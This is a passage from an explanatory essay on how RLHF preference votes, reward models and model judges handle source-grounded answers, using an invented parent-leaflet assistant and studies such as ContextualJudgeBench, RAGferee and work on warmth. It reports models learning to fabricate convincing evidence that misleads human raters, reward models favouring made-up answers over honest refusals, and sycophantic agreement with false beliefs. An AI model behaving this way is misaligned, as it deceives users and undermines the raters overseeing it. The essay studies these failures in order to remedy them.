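Developers also use votes to train new models, and models now do much of the judging in evaluations. If raters undervalue supporting evidence, or don't notice when it's missing, both practices can spread that weakness to answers no human rater sees.

### From votes to a training signal

Researchers call training on votes *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) divides the usual procedure into three stages:

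1. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers.
2. They collect votes on pairs of answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which reads a question and an answer and returns a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps it close to its starting version.

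The second stage commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model computes a score from the text of each answer, rather than giving each system one fixed score, so it can score answers that nobody has voted on. But the votes don't include reasons, so the reward model learns to use whatever features of the text help predict the votes.

### An invented example with four kinds of answer

Suppose that when parents vote on the leaflet assistant's answers, support from the leaflet adds 0.5 to an answer's score and a conversational manner adds 1.0 (both numbers are invented). An unsupported conversational answer scores 1.0 and a supported plain one scores 0.5, so the unsupported answer wins 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62% of the votes. A supported conversational answer scores 1.5, so it beats the unsupported conversational answer 62% of the time and the supported plain one 73% of the time.

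What training does with these scores depends on which answers the model can already write. If the penalty has strength λ and training works perfectly, then

new share of an answer ∝ old share × exp(score / λ)

A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and stronger training. The table uses λ = 0.25 and starts with equal shares of each available kind of answer:

| Kind of answer | Score | All four available: before → after | No supported conversational answers: before → after |
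|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, conversational | 1.5 | 25% → 86.5% | – |
| Unsupported, conversational | 1.0 | 25% → 11.7% | 33% → 86.7% |
| Supported, plain | 0.5 | 25% → 1.6% | 33% → 11.7% |
| Unsupported, plain | 0 | 25% → 0.2% | 33% → 1.6% |

When all four kinds of answer are available, the total share of supported answers rises from 50% to 88%. When supported conversational answers are unavailable, it falls from 33% to 12%. The same votes therefore make the assistant more faithful in the first case and less faithful in the second, although parents value support in both.

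Training on votes may not make supported conversational answers common if the model rarely writes them at the start. If they make up 1% of its answers and each other kind makes up 33%, the formula raises their share to only 16%, while unsupported conversational answers reach 73%. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.1, supported conversational answers would reach 82%, but the stronger training would also exploit any mistakes in the reward model more fully. It is safer to teach the model to write supported conversational answers before using votes. Dziri and colleagues' rewritten dialogues and Worledge and colleagues' entailed answers show that people and models can produce them.

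The example also assumes that the reward model can distinguish answers the leaflet supports from those it doesn't. Unless the model's input includes the leaflet, it can only estimate support from the wording, and much of the 0.5 for support may disappear. Supported and unsupported conversational answers would then score about the same, so training would do little to favour either.

### How models score source-based answers

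Real reward models and model judges often prefer the wrong answer when a source is involved. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested this with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries with their source texts. The pairs follow an order of priorities:

1. *Refusal*: the better answer declines if the source lacks the information, and answers if the source has it.
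2. *Faithfulness*: if both answers attempt the question, the better one has more support from the source.
3. *Completeness*: if both are equally faithful, the better one covers more of the essential information.
4. *Concision*: if both are equally complete, the better one has less unnecessary material.

Under these rules, the plain reply about the honey muffin would beat the botulism reply, even if a parent would find the extra sentence useful. The rules are a policy choice that suits a company whose assistant must stick to its documents, not a finding about what readers want.

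The researchers built some pairs from existing human ratings and others by having models write or alter answers. They showed each pair to a judge twice, in both orders, and counted the judge as correct only if it chose the better answer both times, so random choices would score 25%. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues later ran reward models on the same pairs in *RAGferee*. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and random choices would score 50%.

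| The better answer… | o1 (judge) | SFRJudge-70B (judge) | Skywork 27B (reward model) | RAGferee 24B (reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, because the source allows it | 96.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Declines, because the source doesn't | 48.4% | 32.4% | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Is more faithful (questions) | 84.4% | 60.8% | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Is more faithful (summaries) | 59.2% | 54.8% | 61.2% | 75.6% |
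| Is more complete (questions) | 48.4% | 40.8% | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Is more complete (summaries) | 63.7% | 53.4% | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Is more concise (questions) | 15.3% | 44.7% | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| Is more concise (summaries) | 27.0% | 36.1% | 49.6% | 57.0% |
| All pairs | 55.3% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 75.2% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

OpenAI's o1 was the best of the 20 models that Xu and colleagues tested, but it dates from 2024, and the others are about as old. Skywork 27B is a general reward model, trained on 80,000 preference pairs. When the source didn't contain the answer, it scored a made-up answer higher than an honest refusal 77% of the time, and a smaller Skywork model did so 92% of the time. Training an assistant against such a reward model would teach it to make up an answer whenever its search didn't find one.

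Newer tests show the same tendency. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that most open-weight and specialist reward models did only slightly better than chance on ContextualJudgeBench, and that models often ranked an attempted answer above a refusal even when the source didn't contain enough information to answer.

The concision scores are harder to interpret. On question answering, o1's 15.3% is below chance, so it favoured the longer answers, which averaged 281 tokens against 116 for the concise ones. But the researchers made some of the longer answers by inserting direct quotations from the source. A judge could therefore score poorly either for favouring length or for favouring quotations that readers can check.

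Judges also reached some correct choices for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o checked whether six models' explanations used the right criterion, and accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only correct choices that passed this check were counted. The explanations were mostly sound for refusal and faithfulness but not for completeness and concision. GPT-4o is an imperfect checker, since it scored only 45.8% on the same benchmark.

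### A reward model trained to check the source

Coman and colleagues (2025) turn existing question-and-answer data into preference pairs that reward support from sources over style. They took questions and web passages from a Microsoft collection, had several open models write answers, and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to label them. In most pairs, the preferred answer addresses the question and is supported by the passages, while the rejected one fails to do at least one of these. In a tenth of the pairs, the passages don't contain the answer, and the preferred response states that they don't.

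Their best reward model, trained on only 4,000 pairs, scored 75.2%, 15.5 points above Skywork 27B. The abstract describes this as an improvement over models with 70 billion or more parameters, but those models were judges that had to choose correctly in both orders, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

The researchers also trained versions without the source passages. The best model's score fell from 75.2% to 56.9%, close to the scores of the general reward models. This fits the idea that a reward model needs the source passages to learn to judge support. However, the researchers also stopped using the factuality label to choose the pairs, so removing the passages may not explain the whole drop.

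The result reversed on another test, RAG-RewardBench, where Skywork 27B scored 74.1% and the best RAGferee model 63.1%. Removing the sources from the test lowered Skywork's score by only about four points and raised the scores of all the RAGferee models. Coman and colleagues conclude that this benchmark mostly tests general preferences, which is plausible if a model can get 70% without reading the sources. The result could also mean that the RAGferee models learned a narrow idea of support that doesn't transfer well. Nobody compared DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgements. The researchers also did not use their reward models to train an assistant, so it's unknown how much more faithful the assistant would become.

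### Higher approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF and examined the results. In two experiments, they gave Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a long passage, a question and two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. One experiment used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other used one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. In a third experiment, they rewarded a coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each program, which stood in for human checks.

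The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, with a bonus for getting it right:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

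Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point fall for the first row. The trained model invented more convincing evidence than the original model and argued more consistently for its choice. When it made up statistics about open-access publishing, one reader wrote that they agreed because the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. The readers had the passage on the screen, but few could have read it all, because passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and readers had three minutes.

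In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original paper's code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, ran it again and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

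The original numbers are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary training on votes does. One failed replication can't show that ordinary training is harmless either, especially since it covered only one of the three settings. But the training bugs don't change how people responded to the finished models. Paid readers with a source in front of them accepted 70% of one model's wrong answers, so a short look at a long document is a weak safeguard against persuasive text.

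### Training for warmth

If people vote for friendly answers, training on votes will make a model friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether friendliness itself makes models less accurate. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses rather than on votes. The models all date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1.

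On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions, so the abstract's "10 to 30" points must refer to particular models or conditions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees with the false belief, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

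As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, not fine-tuning in general, caused the loss of reliability. Instructing models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. The preprint's title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), was more definite than the published version's, which uses "can reduce".

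Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that explanation. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original responses and once with warm rewrites. These are the average changes over the three models, calculated from their results:

| Test | Original responses | Warm rewrites |
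|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | −7 points | −6 points |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | −7 points | −7 points |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | −5 points | −5 points |

Fine-tuning on these conversations reduced accuracy as much without added warmth as with it. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions. But that doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models kept their accuracy after training on similar chats. Those models were larger and were trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Shi and colleagues' comparison is also imperfect because a model rewrote only the warm responses, which may have improved them in ways other than warmth.

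Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth can still do harm. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, either with a warm tone throughout or with a tone that suited each task. Most accuracy losses shrank or disappeared. But on a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the uniformly warm versions scored 9 to 23 points below the models without this training, and below the versions with varied tone in all three cases. The evidence therefore suggests that making a model warm all the time is risky, but not that every friendly answer is less accurate. The models in both studies had no source to follow, so the leaflet team would need to measure for itself how warmth affects whether answers are supported by their source.

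### Rewarding support separately

The simplest remedy is to reward supported answers separately instead of relying on votes to favor them. In the invented example, suppose a checker adds 1.0 to the score of every supported answer. The supported plain answer then scores 1.5, and the unsupported conversational one scores 1.0. Even when the model can't write supported conversational answers, training with this bonus raises the share of supported answers from 33% to 88%. Without the bonus, training lowers it to 12%.

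Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that changing the reward helps. When they trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. But the experiment used known right answers, which developers rarely have for new questions, and its results came from the same disputed code.

A reward for support also needs a reliable checker. Small specialist models can check support fairly well. MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, picked the more faithful answer in 83% of question-answering pairs on ContextualJudgeBench and 70% of summary pairs, where chance is 50%. But *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found that a stronger Claude judge detected many more added claims in the same answers than a weaker one, and that the comparison between two assistants depended on the judge. Training will teach a model to exploit whatever its checker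 misses. The model could also earn the reward with empty answers, like the one about wind energy that Jacovi and colleagues describe, so the reward must also depend on whether the model answers the question.

Another option is to apply criteria in order, as ContextualJudgeBench does, so that tone can't compensate for a missing source. Telling a judge to use this order isn't enough, since accuracy improved only slightly even when Xu and colleagues named the one criterion that mattered for each pair. The largest gains were on concision and on refusing unanswerable questions. A vote among several judges rarely beat the best single judge. The RAGferee results suggest that training works better than instructions. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* also reports consistent gains in most categories from fine-tuning on source-based pairs, although some of the training pairs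 came from the same benchmark as the test.

A developer can also improve the votes by having raters check the evidence first. In Łajewska and Balog's experiment, workers chose the better answer about twice as often once they saw explanations, though the experiment measured trust and trained no model. Wen and colleagues' study shows that access to the source isn't enough if raters have no time to use it, so the relevant lines should appear next to each claim. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary votes and another on votes cast after checking, then compare how often sources support each model's answers.

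### Why holistic votes are still useful

A support score doesn't measure which of two faithful answers a parent would rather read. The quotation and the plain reply about honey both have full support, and only parents can say whether the plain reply is easier to use. Assessors ranked the carefully checked reports from Irankhah and colleagues' TREC system well below RMIT's, which shows the danger of concentrating on citations.

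Reward models also seem to learn more about completeness from general preference data than from support-based pairs. On the completeness of summaries, the four general reward models that Coman and colleagues tested scored 70–73%, while the four RAGferee models scored 63–67%. People may favor complete answers when they vote, even if no one has defined completeness for them.

The leaflet team could use both signals without adding them together. The assistant would write several answers to each question, a checker would discard any that the leaflet doesn't support, and a reward model trained on parents' votes would choose among the rest. If the checker discarded them all, the assistant would say that the leaflet doesn't cover the question.

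Suppose the assistant has produced only a supported plain answer and an unsupported conversational one, with the invented scores from earlier. A reward model on its own would always choose the unsupported answer. With a checker that catches 80% of unsupported answers and never rejects a supported one, the unsupported answer would be chosen 20% of the time. If a supported conversational answer were also available, the reward model would always choose it, because parents' votes favour both support and a conversational style.
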